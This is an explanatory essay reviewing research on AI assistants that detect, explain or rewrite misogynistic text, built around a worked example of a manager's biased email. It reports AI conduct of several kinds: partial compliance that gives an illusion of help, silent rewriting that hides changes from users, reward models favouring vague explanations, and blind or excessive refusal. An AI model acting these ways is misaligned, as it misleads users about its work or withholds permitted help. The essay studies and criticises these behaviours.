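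Some correct verdicts had incorrect explanations. In English, 37% of the correct verdicts came with the wrong reasons, so a developer can't judge a model's explanations by how well it detects misogyny. *HateXScore* (2026), which proposes a way to score explanations of hate speech, describes the same problem in small models that classify posts fairly well but quote irrelevant words as evidence.

Asking for reasons could even make the verdicts worse. Llama caught 74% of the Italian messages when it gave only a verdict, but 48% when it also had to write out the implied assumption. A differently worded request brought the figure back to 73%, so the drop isn't inevitable. In one case, the model concluded that an insult calling a woman an anorexic liar wasn't misogynistic because anorexia affects both men and women.

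Muti and colleagues concluded that the models were drawing on common stereotypes about women learned in training and hardly reasoning about the message. A follow-up study, *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It listed 13 "social dynamics", such as victim blaming, double standards and belittling women's emotions, and asked nine models to choose the ones behind each message. The best score in English was 0.16 out of 1, compared with 0.08 for random guessing.

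The models often relied on individual words instead of the meaning of the text. One labelled "You can't blame them for being stupid" as victim blaming, apparently because of the word "blame", and labelled "the next girl to reject me" as a rejection of feminism. A model that works this way might pick out "emotional" in Mark's email and criticise him for belittling Priya's feelings, when the problem is that he judges her ability to lead by those feelings.

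Models did better when they could explain in their own words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave a correct explanation for 76 of 100 English texts and 62 of 100 Italian ones. But Muti and colleagues found many of its explanations very general. One Italian commenter hinted that a woman was a prostitute by saying she stood on the freeway like Elodie, a singer. The model's explanation was only that the text implied some criticism of Elodie's behaviour, which the commenter would already know.

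### Looking things up first

If models fail because they lack background knowledge, supplying some should help. Crescenzi and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant text and adds it to the model's instructions.

One of their examples concerns Elena Cecchettin, an Italian woman whose sister Giulia was murdered by an ex-boyfriend in 2023. Elena spoke publicly about the killing of women, and a post suggested her as woman of the year. A commenter replied that silence would be more dignified than making a spectacle of a tragedy. The system handles such a comment in four steps:

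1. **Retrieval.** It picks out names in the comment and the headline above it and finds their Wikipedia pages. Other versions of the system look up slang in Wiktionary, or search two feminist books, Kate Manne's *Down Girl* and Debbie Ging and Eugenia Siapera's *Gender Hate Online*.
2. **First compression.** Each sentence on a Wikipedia page earns 3 points for mentioning the person, 2 for containing a word such as "femicide" or "harassment", and 1 for being among the first three sentences. The system keeps the best eight at most. For slang, it keeps only the definitions that Wiktionary marks as vulgar, derogatory or offensive.
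3. **Second compression.** The system turns the comment and each remaining sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It drops sentences that score 0.3 or less. Slang definitions skip this step because they are already short.
4. **Explanation.** Llama 3.1 8B reads the comment, the headline and the surviving text, then writes the implied assumption and a verdict.

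Without retrieval, the model explained the comment as saying that the media exploit women to attract an audience. With the Wikipedia page, its explanation identified the actual insult, that women who speak publicly about their suffering are undignified.

The table shows what share of the misogynistic messages the model caught, using the better of the Italian and English instructions where the researchers tried both:

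| What the model received | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 84% | 97% |
| Message and headline | 89% | no headlines available |
| The same, with Wikipedia | 88% | 96% |
| The same, with slang definitions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, with feminist books | 92% | 72% |

Looking things up improved detection slightly in Italian, where many comments refer to people in the news. It made detection worse in English, especially with the books. The English messages are mostly blunt jokes, and a passage of feminist theory may only distract a small model from them.

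These percentages don't show how good the detector is, because every message in both collections is misogynistic. A program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In another test, a much smaller version of Llama with Wikipedia caught 95% of the Italian messages, more than the larger model did. The smaller model may have been better at spotting misogyny or may just have answered "yes" more often. Finding out which would require a test that includes messages that aren't misogynistic.

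Two annotators each compared the explanations for 100 Italian and 100 English messages without knowing which system had written which. In Italian, they preferred an explanation written with retrieval 88 times and one written without it 18 times. In English, the counts were 86 and 27. Otherwise, they judged theDIFFERENT explanations tied or rejected them all, with 61 such rejections in Italian.

The comparison favoured retrieval, though, because each message could have up to three explanations written with retrieval, one from each source, but only one written without it. An annotator choosing at random would have picked an explanation with retrieval more than twice as often as one without it in Italian, and about twice as often in English. Comparing one source at a time is fairer. In Italian, the annotators preferred the explanation based on the feminist books 41% of the time it was available,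 compared with 22% for the one without retrieval. In English, the figures were closer, at 54% and 46%.

The annotators also scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for how well the message and the retrieved text supported it. Retrieval raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.78 in Italian but made no real difference in English, where the average was already about 1.3. Even with retrieval, the Italian average stayed below 1, the score for a partly right explanation.

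Both annotators co-wrote the paper, and at first they agreed only modestly on which explanations were better. They prioritized messages for which the system had found more material, and they judged only one small model's explanations. The result is promising for comments about public figures and coded slang, but Mark's email contains neither. Wikipedia has no page on Priya, and of the three sources, only the books would contain much about women in authority.

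A better model might help Mark more than a better library. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic, wrote explanations of sexist videos for *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), and annotators rated them about as highly as explanations written by people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so a current assistant would probably misread him less often than the small models' error rates suggest. But larger models don't always do better. In *HateXScore*, Qwen 7B clearly outperformed several of them on implicit hate.

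### Training that favours vague explanations

A capable model can still explain misogyny poorly if its training rewards poor explanations. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. Reward models usually give higher scores to answers that seem safe. An explanation of misogyny has to state an ugly stereotype, which can look unsafe.

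Vecchi and colleagues tested four language models on 30,899 posts from the Social Bias Frames collection. Each model wrote three explanations of every post: one given only the post, one given also whether people had found it offensive, and one given also the group and stereotype that annotators had identified. The explanation written with the stereotype should usually be the most accurate.

For offensive posts, human raters slightly preferred explanations written with the stereotype to those written with only the verdict, choosing them 59% of the time. Two widely used reward models chose them 28% and 23% of the time, and language models acting as judges did so 11% of the time. Explanations with the offensive content cleaned up received rewards 37% higher on average.

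Training an assistant on such scores might teach it to tell Mark that his wording "may come across as unprofessional". That is safe and polite, but it leaves out the stereotype he needs to know about.

The researchers' remedy, a reward model called HARM, learns from pairs of explanations. It gives each explanation a score, R, and treats the chance that A is better than B as

P(A better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

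A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. To match the human raters' 59%, the explanation with the stereotype would need an average lead of only about 0.36 points. But HARM was trained with that explanation as the winner for every offensive post, and it then preferred it in 79% of pairs. HARM may therefore overvalue explanations that name the stereotype, which the older reward models undervalue. Vecchi and colleagues have used HARM only to score finished explanations, so it isn't clear whether training with it would produce better ones.

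### Text with no acceptable version

*DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) describes a system that explains why a message is toxic and then uses the explanation to write a cleaner version. A separate program compares the two versions and warns the user if the meaning has changed.

Explaining first seemed to improve Llama 2's rewriting. A classifier judged 96% of its rewrites non-toxic, compared with 92% when it rewrote without explaining. Two smaller models showed no such gain. Refusals also count as non-toxic, although they don't help someone who wants to send an email. The ordinary chat version of Llama 2 scored 98%, often by refusing to rewrite anything.

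Two raters gave the explanations top marks for relevance in 86% of cases and for being convincing in 70%. "Convincing" meant that a user would agree to change the text, but the raters hadn't written the texts and so had no reason to defend them. In Kiritchenko and colleagues' experiment on replies to stereotypes, ratings like these didn't predict whether a reply reduced bias.

The warning about changed meaning matters because some messages have no acceptable version that keeps their meaning. Khondaker and colleagues give the example of a message that abuses American airport security staff and calls them thieves. Their system's cleaned-up version calls the staff frustrating and unprofessional, which removes the accusation of theft along with the slurs. The researchers' program for spotting such changes was right about 83% of the time, so it would miss some and raise some false alarms.

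In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), native speakers tried to rewrite toxic messages without changing their meaning. They succeeded with 31% of the German messages, 43% of the Hindi ones and 56% of the Arabic ones. The project dealt mainly with vulgar language and excluded deep insults and hatred. Misogyny is often harder to rewrite because hostility may be the whole point of the message. "Women shouldn't be allowed to vote" has no rude word to remove, and any polite version either keeps the demand or changes the meaning.

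Mark's email is a mixed case because a rewrite can keep his preference for Tom but not his claim about women. The rewrite in the first section dropped the claim without telling him, while a DetoxLLM-style warning would at least have shown him that something had been removed. An explanation has an advantage over a rewrite here because it can criticize an opinion without attributing a different one to the writer.

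### People who disagree about what is sexist

All these tests use human judgement as the right answer, but people often disagree about sexism. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 348 people who labelled English tweets. One person labelled 10.5% of their tweets sexist, and another labelled 93%. Each person saw only about 57 tweets, and different groups saw different ones, so differences between the tweets account for some of that gap.

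Trained annotators disagree too. According to *Explaining Matters* (2025), the SemEval annotators agreed unanimously on no more than a third of the test comments in each of the eleven finer types. Kirk and colleagues re-examined 100 comments that the ten best systems had all misclassified, and decided that the human label was wrong for 24 of them.

Sexism is no easier to identify in parliamentary speeches. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), two annotators' agreement on whether speeches were sexist was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude's agreement with their final labels was higher, at 0.49, but the annotators had resolved their disagreements to produce those labels.

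Some of the disagreement follows people's attitudes. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 people in the UK, recruited through a website for paid tasks, relabel 1,600 texts, most of them from the SemEval data. Their agreement was 0.02, practically none. Carelessness may explain part of this, since such workers don't always read closely.

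The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs. Those who scored high on hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage, were less likely to call a text sexist. So were those who strongly favoured social hierarchies. Those who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to call a text sexist, though the highest scorers didn't clearly differ from moderate ones. The difference between men and women was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several characteristics.

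Hostile neosexism had a large estimated effect of −1.54 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of calling a text sexist by about 0.21. If a moderate scorer had a 50% chance of calling a text sexist, a high scorer would have only about an 18% chance. This estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 41%.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that the main series of competitions on this kind of disagreement varied its annotators only by gender and age. If Jiang and colleagues are right, annotators' attitudes may matter more than either.

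This is a problem for an assistant, because people who write hostile things about women probably resemble the annotators who are least likely to see the hostility. If criticism has to seem valid before it works, "this is sexist" is a poor way to begin. Mark may find it easier to consider a narrower claim, such as that his sentence treats emotion as a reason not to put women in charge. A little evidence suggests that people agree more readily about what a message implies than about whether it is sexist. In *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, Italian annotators and an expert tended to identify similar assumptions in different words, although they already knew that the messages were misogynistic.

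### Explanations for people who did nothing wrong

Even if everybody agreed about what counts as misogyny, most explanations could still go to the wrong people. Suppose that 1% of messages are misogynistic, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are misogynistic and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. The share of flagged writers who deserve an explanation is

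90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The other 85% would hear what was wrong with a message that had nothing wrong with it. The detector isn't especially bad. Innocent messages are so common that a small error rate produces a lot of mistakes, and the result depends heavily on how rare misogyny is:

| Share of messages that are misogynistic | Correctly flagged, per 10,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 10,000 | Flagged writers who deserve an explanation |
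|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,160 | 380 | 85% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The top row uses the share of sexist comments in the SemEval data, which the organisers deliberately filled with comments likely to be sexist. Kirk and colleagues suggest that abuse of all kinds may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of ordinary online content, and sexism is only part of that. A detector that scores very well in a competition could therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags on a real platform.

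A model that has to explain a false alarm may invent a reason for it. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that raised more false alarms in Greek than in other languages, which led to more irrelevant or incorrect information in its Greek explanations. A mistaken block annoys the writer, and a mistaken explanation also accuses him of holding a view he never expressed. In Chaney and colleagues' experiment, 20 men objected that their critic had attributed such a view to them.

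Errors in the explanations make the figures worse. If the model correctly explained 76% of the misogynistic messages, as GPT-4o-mini did in English, only about 68 of the 585 flagged writers (12%) would have written a misogynistic message and received a correct explanation of it.

A developer could make the detector more cautious. If it caught only 60% of misogynistic messages but wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the others, it would flag 60 writers correctly and about 50 wrongly, so more than half of those flagged would deserve the explanation. It would also miss 40 misogynistic messages instead of 10. Missing that many would be hard to accept if the messages were threats, but for stereotypes in private emails it is probably better than wrongly accusing hundreds of people.

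## Building explanations into a language model

A developer who has chosen a cautious detector still has to decide what Mark will see when it flags his email. Several research teams have built tools that explain or rewrite offensive text, and others have tested how people react when a chatbot refuses their requests. These studies help with design, but they mostly measure what people like. None followed writers to see whether an explanation changed what they wrote later.

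### Tools that comment on a text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeMod*, describe a tool that checks posts for Weibo, a Chinese social network, before their authors publish them. The researchers first surveyed 493 people and interviewed 30 about what such a tool should do. Of the 30, 26 wanted to know how readers might react to a post, and one of them disliked being preached at. The tool relies on OpenAI's ChatGPT and works in four steps:

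1. It tells the user whether the post is toxic and highlights the words responsible.
2. It explains why those words are a problem.
3. If the user picks a reader, such as a parent, a friend or a stranger, it writes what that person might reply. It imitates people the user knows by drawing on their past comments to the user.
4. If the user asks, it suggests a milder version in the user's own style. To learn the style, it takes harmless posts from the user's history, swaps in toxic words, and shows ChatGPT the pairs in reverse, from toxic to harmless. It then checks the new version and rewrites it again if necessary.

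Mark could use the third step to see how Priya might answer his email, much like the Twitter replies that asked writers to take their target's perspective. But the answer would be invented, and one tester complained that the simulated friend didn't sound like the real one.

Thirty-five Weibo users, most of whom had also taken part in the design interviews, tried DeMod for a week. Thirty-two were willing to accept its verdicts when they came with explanations, but only 16 rated the explanations accurate. People may therefore accept a tool whose explanations they doubt, so their approval is weak evidence that the explanations are good. In a separate test on 6,431 labelled posts, about half of them toxic, DeMod's verdict was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

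The rewriting seemed to work better. Of 3,211 toxic posts, only 170 still counted as toxic afterwards, and these were mostly about region or gender. But some users complained that the tool had turned their criticism into something neutral or even positive.

In the researchers' demonstration of DeMod, the sample post complains that some celebrities' fans bully female artists, and calls the fans repulsive. DeMod highlights "bully" and "repulsive", then suggests saying that the fans' attitude towards female artists is "perplexing", which removes the accusation of bullying. A tool meant to reduce misogyny could weaken complaints about misogyny in the same way.

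In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked disabled people, the group the texts were about, to judge explanations of ableist language. Ableism is prejudice against disabled people. In the first study, 110 disabled participants read short stories written by GPT-4o, marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested corrections. The researchers merged the participants' answers into one set of comments for each story. In the second study, just over 100 other disabled people compared these comments with GPT-4o's own, believing that both came from AI.

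Participants agreed with the two sets of comments equally often, about 72% of the time. When asked which they preferred, 44% chose GPT-4o's comments, 23% chose the human ones and the rest had no preference. GPT-4o wrote plainly and hedged, with phrases such as "may reinforce stereotypes". The human comments were more political and more moving, but also wordier, and their corrections didn't always match their explanations, possibly because several people's answers had been merged. Some participants found GPT-4o's writing sterile, and one objected that it had removed a character's deafness from the story.

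The participants in the second study had not written the stories, so they did not have to accept criticism of their own words. They also all had some background in diversity or disability training. The study shows that people from the affected group can find AI explanations acceptable, but a writer like Mark might still reject them.

Smith and her co-authors also discuss telling a disabled person, "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee". They point out that the remark is easy to explain but hard to correct, because a version that keeps the compliment tends to keep the assumption behind it. The protective version of Mark's email, in which he says he'd hate to see Priya put through so much stress, has the same problem, so an assistant may have to explain benevolent sexism without offering a rewrite.

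A rewrite also affects the people who read it. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024), in *MISGENDERMENDER*, surveyed 33 gender-diverse people in the United States about misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender). More than three quarters wanted software to detect it. About two thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media, where slightly more favoured hiding or deleting the post.

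Some respondents preferred to see the original and interpret it themselves. Others worried about free speech, or feared that correcting a hostile person's words would make them look like an ally. Silently rewriting Mark's email carries the same risk, since Dan would think Mark was fairer than his draft suggests. The survey was small and concerned misgendering, which software can check against a person's stated pronouns, so it is only a rough guide to opinions on rewriting misogyny.

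### How people take a refusal

An assistant that politely declines to polish Mark's sentence has still refused part of his request. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of refusing in two studies, one about things a model can't do and one about things its rules forbid. Brief refusals without a reason frustrated participants most and were rated less useful and less appropriate. Participants generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

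Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 Americans, each of whom rated eight responses. The researchers gave participants a question and a motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find ones that could offend people. The answer took one of five forms:

| Response | What it does | How people took it |
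|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers the question | Best |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without admitting that it is holding back | Best of the refusals |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why | In between, and good for transparency |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | In between |
| Flat refusal | Declines in a few words | Worst |

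Giving reasons therefore made a refusal easier to accept, but partial compliance worked even better. Its negative effect on measures such as satisfaction was less than half that of a flat refusal. The motive assigned to participants made little difference overall, though those assigned a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal than those assigned a harmless one.

These ratings are a poor basis for deciding how to respond to misogyny. Participants were happiest when the model did what they asked, even for a malicious purpose, so an assistant that maximised satisfaction would polish Mark's stereotype without comment. Partial compliance also works by creating what the researchers call an illusion of compliance. The nearest equivalent for Mark is a silent rewrite, which looks like the help he asked for but isn't. The participants were also playing a role, and the researchers didn't measure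 what they did next.

A refusal can be wrong as well as annoying. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a way to classify refusals, describes research on "blind refusal", where models decline to help people get round a rule without considering whether the rule is just. An assistant that objected to every sentence containing "women" and "emotional" would make a similar mistake if it turned away a woman complaining that her manager had said women were too emotional to lead.

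### Instructions and separate detectors

The simplest way to build explanations into a model is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. For Mark's assistant, it might read:

> If the user's draft relies on a stereotype about women that could affect how somebody is treated, say so once, in at most two sentences. Quote the words, say what they imply and who they could disadvantage. Don't call the user sexist. If a fact could justify the remark, ask for it. Never change the user's claim without saying so. If the text threatens or abuses someone, decline briefly.

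A developer can write instructions in the system prompt in an afternoon and change them the next day. But the model has to identify the stereotype, judge whether it matters and word the explanation in one reply, and the developer can't easily see which step went wrong. The instructions may also make the model find fault too often. Smith and her co-authors first gave GPT-4o a set of guides on ableist language and found its comments inconsistent and overly critical. They got better results from two plain requests, one about the individual phrases and a second about the story as a whole. Adding a long handbook on sexism to the system prompt might therefore make the assistant worse.

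A developer can also use one program to flag drafts and another to write the explanations. The developer can then adjust how often the assistant comments without changing the content of its explanations. But if the first program wrongly flags Mark's email and the second is instructed to explain why the email is sexist, the second will probably make up a reason.

The explainer should therefore be able to answer that nothing is wrong, in which case Mark receives no explanation. In the previous section's example, only 90 of 585 flagged writers had written something misogynistic. Suppose the explainer dismisses 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real cases. That leaves 81 real cases and 99 false alarms, so 45% of the remaining writers deserve an explanation, compared with 15% before. The gain depends on the explainer making different mistakes from the program that flagged the text, which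 might not happen if both are copies of the same model.

A third check can compare the explanation with the draft to confirm that the quoted words appear there, that the explanation attributes no view to Mark that he didn't express, and that any rewrite keeps his other points. Each check makes the user wait longer, though. DeMod's testers already complained about waiting for the simulated replies, and Mark only wanted his email polished.

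### Training a model to give reasons

Developers can also train a model to give reasons without being instructed to. In 2022, Hyunwoo Kim, Youngjae Yu and colleagues published *ProsocialDialog*, a collection of about 58,000 conversations in which one speaker makes troubling remarks and the other answers constructively. The language model GPT-3 wrote most of the troubling remarks, and paid workers wrote the answers, basing them on short "rules of thumb" about acceptable behaviour. For Mark's email, such a rule might be that you shouldn't use people's gender to judge whether they can lead.

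A developer trains a model on these conversations to predict the constructive answer from what came before. The model can also learn to write the rule of thumb first and base its reply on it, which makes its reasoning easier to check. This should produce an assistant that neither agrees with a troubling remark nor changes the subject.

The training data limits what the model can learn. GPT-3 wrote one side of the conversations, but it has no stake in winning an argument, so its messages are a poor substitute for those of an angry man whose comment has just been removed. The workers wrote answers that seemed constructive, but nobody checked whether they would change a real offender. A model trained mostly on conversations that begin with something troubling may also learn to see problems in ordinary ones, so developers need to include many harmless messages that call for no comment.

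Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed a method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that needs far fewer human-written examples. Developers write a list of principles, and the model uses them to improve its own answers. The training has two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of one of the principles, and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers.
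2. The model writes pairs of answers to further requests. A model judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better, and these judgements train a reward model for further training.

Suppose one principle is to choose the answer that best explains what a message implies without attacking its writer. If the model's first answer to Mark is "I can't help with sexist content", the criticism might be that this labels him without explaining anything. The revised answer could quote the phrase and explain what it implies about women. After thousands of such corrections, the model should give this kind of explanation in its first answer.

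Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading the subject. They found that too much training made some answers harsh and filled others with stock reassurances that the user was valued. They dealt with this partly by adding principles against preachy answers. The model also acts as its own critic, which is a harder problem. If it doesn't detect the stereotype in Mark's email, it will approve a bad answer and then learn from it. The judge may also score vague explanations higher, as the reward models in the previous section did.

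Training changes the model for every user and is slow to reverse, so a developer should begin with a system prompt and a separate detector. The developer can switch these on for some users and off for others, which also allows a test of whether explanations work.

### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room for explanations in their published rules, but neither wants its models to preach. The first draft of OpenAI's rules, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), told models to discourage hate but also included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In February 2025, OpenAI instead said that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda but should give critical feedback when appropriate.

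OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another change in September 2025, when the company adopted "safe completion" as its style of refusal. This style is meant to give whatever help the safety rules allow, instead of choosing between full help and none. The changes described for December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do.

Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that a user can override. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the rules gives the example of a user who overrides the default against abuse by asking the model to roast them. Mark could presumably ask an assistant to stop commenting on his tone in the same way, but he couldn't use such an instruction to get hateful text about Priya.

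Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lets Claude decline a task without giving reasons. But if Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make clear where it is falling short and not pretend to be doing its best, according to the passage thezvi quotes. This rules out the partial compliance that participants in the experiment on refusals liked so much. Anthropic also lists unrequested lecturing or moralising among the faults of an over-cautious assistant.

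Mark didn't ask for moral advice, so the difference between editing and moralising matters. A good editor would comment on the email and its effects, for example by telling him that a sentence is unfair to Priya and gives Dan no evidence. Commenting on what kind of man writes such an email, or adding a paragraph on the history of women in management, would be moralising.

Models may not follow these rules in practice. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots refusing requests tend to apologise first and then raise the moral stakes. Researchers have begun to check whether models follow their developers' rules, as in *SpecEval* (2025), and a developer could test its assistant's explanations of misogyny in the same way.

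### Answering Mark's three requests

In the first situation, Mark pastes in his own draft and asks for better wording. The assistant should speak up because Dan helps decide who gets the job, and the stereotype is part of the argument against Priya. If Mark had written the same sentence for a villain in a novel, there would be no reason to comment. A suitable answer might return the polished email with this note:

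> I've left a gap where you called Priya "too emotional to lead". That phrase relies on a stereotype about women, and she could lose the job over it without Dan learning anything about her work. What has she done that worries you?

In the note, the assistant tells Mark what the problem is and asks only for a fact that he knows and it doesn't. A question such as "Do you think that's fair?" would feel like a trap, because the assistant obviously has an answer in mind. Asking about Priya also protects Mark if the assistant has misjudged him. If he answers that she shouted at two people last week, the assistant can help him say so and ask how both candidates handle disagreements.

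If Mark replies that he just wants the email polished, the assistant shouldn't repeat itself. It can restore his original sentence and leave the decision to him. Polishing that sentence would make the stereotype more persuasive, but refusing to edit any of the email would penalise him for preferring Tom, which he is entitled to do.

The protective version needs a note without a rewrite:

> Saying you'd hate to see Priya under so much stress makes the decision for her, and she could miss out on the promotion because of it. You could ask her whether she wants the job.

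In the second situation, Mark types only "write an email arguing that women are too emotional to lead". The assistant would have to write the misogyny itself, so it should decline that part. But the same words could come from a trainer preparing a workshop, so the reply should allow for both:

> I won't write an email arguing that, because it would fault women regardless of what they had done. If you're worried about one person, I can help you describe what happened. If you need an example for a class, I can write one for discussion.

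Some requests call for less explanation. If Mark asked for insults or threats to send to Priya, "I won't help with that" would be enough. He would already know that the message was hostile, and on Reddit, longer messages after serious violations were associated with more resistance. An explanation could also prompt him to bargain over which insults are allowed.

In the third situation, Mark asks for a neutral reference and the model adds that Priya is caring but can get emotional. Mark has done nothing that calls for an explanation. It is best to fix the remark before he sees it, and the correction can be silent because it changes nobody else's words. Respondents to Hossain and colleagues' survey were also more willing to let software correct AI-generated text than social media posts.

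If Mark has already seen the sentence, the assistant should say what it got wrong:

> I wrote that Priya "can get emotional", but nothing you told me supports that. It's a stereotype about women, so I've taken it out. If you've already sent the reference, you may want to check that copy.

The developer should then look for the same fault elsewhere. It could request thousands of reference letters, changing only the name between Priya and Tom, and count how often each is described as caring, emotional or decisive. This would also catch flattering stereotypes that look harmless in a single letter. Relying on the model to check its own writing is riskier, because whatever led it to write the stereotype may also keep it from detecting the problem.

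### Objections to an assistant that explains

Many people will say that an assistant should not correct an adult who only wanted help with his grammar. Paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, is especially irritating from a tool they are paying for. Many Reddit users found Foote and colleagues' chatbots condescending.

The main reason to comment on Mark's email, however, is to benefit Priya, who isn't in the conversation and can't object. Mark also keeps control, because he can ignore the note and send his original. A silent rewrite respects him less, since it makes the decision for him and hides it. The objection is much stronger when a text affects nobody else, such as a diary entry written in anger, and an assistant should say less there. Users should also be able to turn off comments in private drafts. Some of the people who do so will be those who most need the comments,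 but they were the least likely to listen.

The objection that people disagree about what counts as sexist is harder to answer. Even in Smith and her co-authors' first study, whose participants were all disabled and had relevant training, agreement about which sentences were ableist ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 across the seven stories (1 is perfect agreement). Some participants in the second study resented the exercise, and one accused its designers of forcing people to use a single set of acceptable words.

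The assistant can avoid part of the dispute by making a narrow claim, such as that the sentence gives Dan no information about what Priya did. It can also say when it is unsure. Neither solves the problem completely, because choosing which sentences to comment on is already a judgement. Reversing the genders is a useful check. If the assistant objects to "she's too emotional to lead" but not to "he's too aggressive to work with children", Mark has good reason to call it biased.

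The disagreement matters more because the same model talks to so many people. A human editor with odd views on sexism may harm a few dozen writers, but a popular assistant trained by an unelected company could press the same views on millions. In experiments, biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions even when those people had been warned, and GPT-4o moved people in a feminist direction without being told to take a side. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that a model nudging many people towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

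Visible explanations are at least easier to argue with than silent rewriting, which could change how a whole office writes without anyone noticing. Publishing the rules helps too. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI put its rules in the public domain so that other developers could use or adapt them, and it has since taken some suggestions from the public. But people who can read or comment on the rules still don't decide them. An employer, a school or a forum could reasonably choose its own standard for when the assistant comments, within limits set by the developer. This would distribute power more widely, although some employers would choose badly.

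Explanations could also teach people to disguise their misogyny, for example by replacing "too emotional" with "lacks the temperament". Li and colleagues recognise that malicious users could exploit DeMod's explanations to craft harmful posts. Their tool makes this easy, because a user can revise a post and recheck it until it passes. They suggest verifying users, limiting how often people can simulate a reader's reaction, and monitoring for misuse.

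An assistant gives less help with evasion if it shows no score or pass mark. It can also explain what the text implies instead of pointing to the trigger word, since a man who understands that the problem is judging women's ability by their supposed emotions will recognise that "lacks the temperament" repeats it. A hostile writer could still use that knowledge to hide his misogyny better, but a silent rewrite would disguise it for him. Explanations therefore help evasion less than rewriting does, but more than a plain block does. An experiment would be needed to find out how often people use explanations this way.

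### A trial with four groups

The developer of a writing assistant could compare the responses directly in a trial. A person would enter the trial when the detector flagged their draft and a second check confirmed the flag. The developer would randomly assign each person to one of four groups and keep them there for three months. The trial would exclude threats, which the assistant would always decline to help with.

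| Group | What a person sees when the assistant flags a sentence |
|---|---|
| Block | "I can't polish this sentence." |
| Rewrite | "I've reworded this sentence", with the new version |
| Explanation | "I can't polish this sentence", with the reason |
| Rewrite with explanation | "I've reworded this sentence", with the new version and the reason |

Blocking here means the assistant won't work on the sentence. The person can still send it, so the block and explanation groups differ only in the reasons they receive. The assistant also discloses its rewrites, so people in every group know which sentence it singled out. The same system should produce the rewritten sentences in both rewrite groups. Testing silent rewriting would require a fifth group whose members had agreed in advance to undisclosed changes.

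This gives two estimates of what reasons add:

without a rewrite: explanation − block

with a rewrite: rewrite with explanation − rewrite

An explanation could easily have a different effect with a rewrite than without one, as in the first section's invented table. People who receive a rewritten sentence may accept it and skip the explanation. A developer who had tested only the combination would then conclude that explanations were hardly worth including, even if they worked well on their own.

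The trial should measure more than whether the assistant flags someone again:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The message sent | Does the final version still rely on the stereotype? | Assuming that people took the advice |
| Later drafts | Text as people first type it, before the assistant responds | Crediting people with the assistant's corrections |
| Disguise | Raters read a random sample of drafts, including ones the detector passed | Counting evasion as improvement |
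| Attitudes | The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, in an apparently separate survey | Mistaking politeness for a change of mind |
| Behaviour | Ratings of fictional job applicants who differ only in gender | Ignoring how people treat women |
| Leaving | Who turns the comments off or stops using the assistant | Mistaking lost users for reformed ones |
| False alarms | Raters review the flagged drafts and users' objections | Overlooking people wrongly accused |

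The main outcome should be how many later drafts rely on a stereotype, as judged by raters who don't know which group the writer was in. Since raters disagree about sexism, several with different attitudes should read each draft and answer a narrow question, such as whether it treats a woman's gender as a reason to doubt her ability. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who leave the study. In the fourth month, the assistant should stop intervening in all four groups. If people who received reasons still write better drafts then, they have probably learned something.

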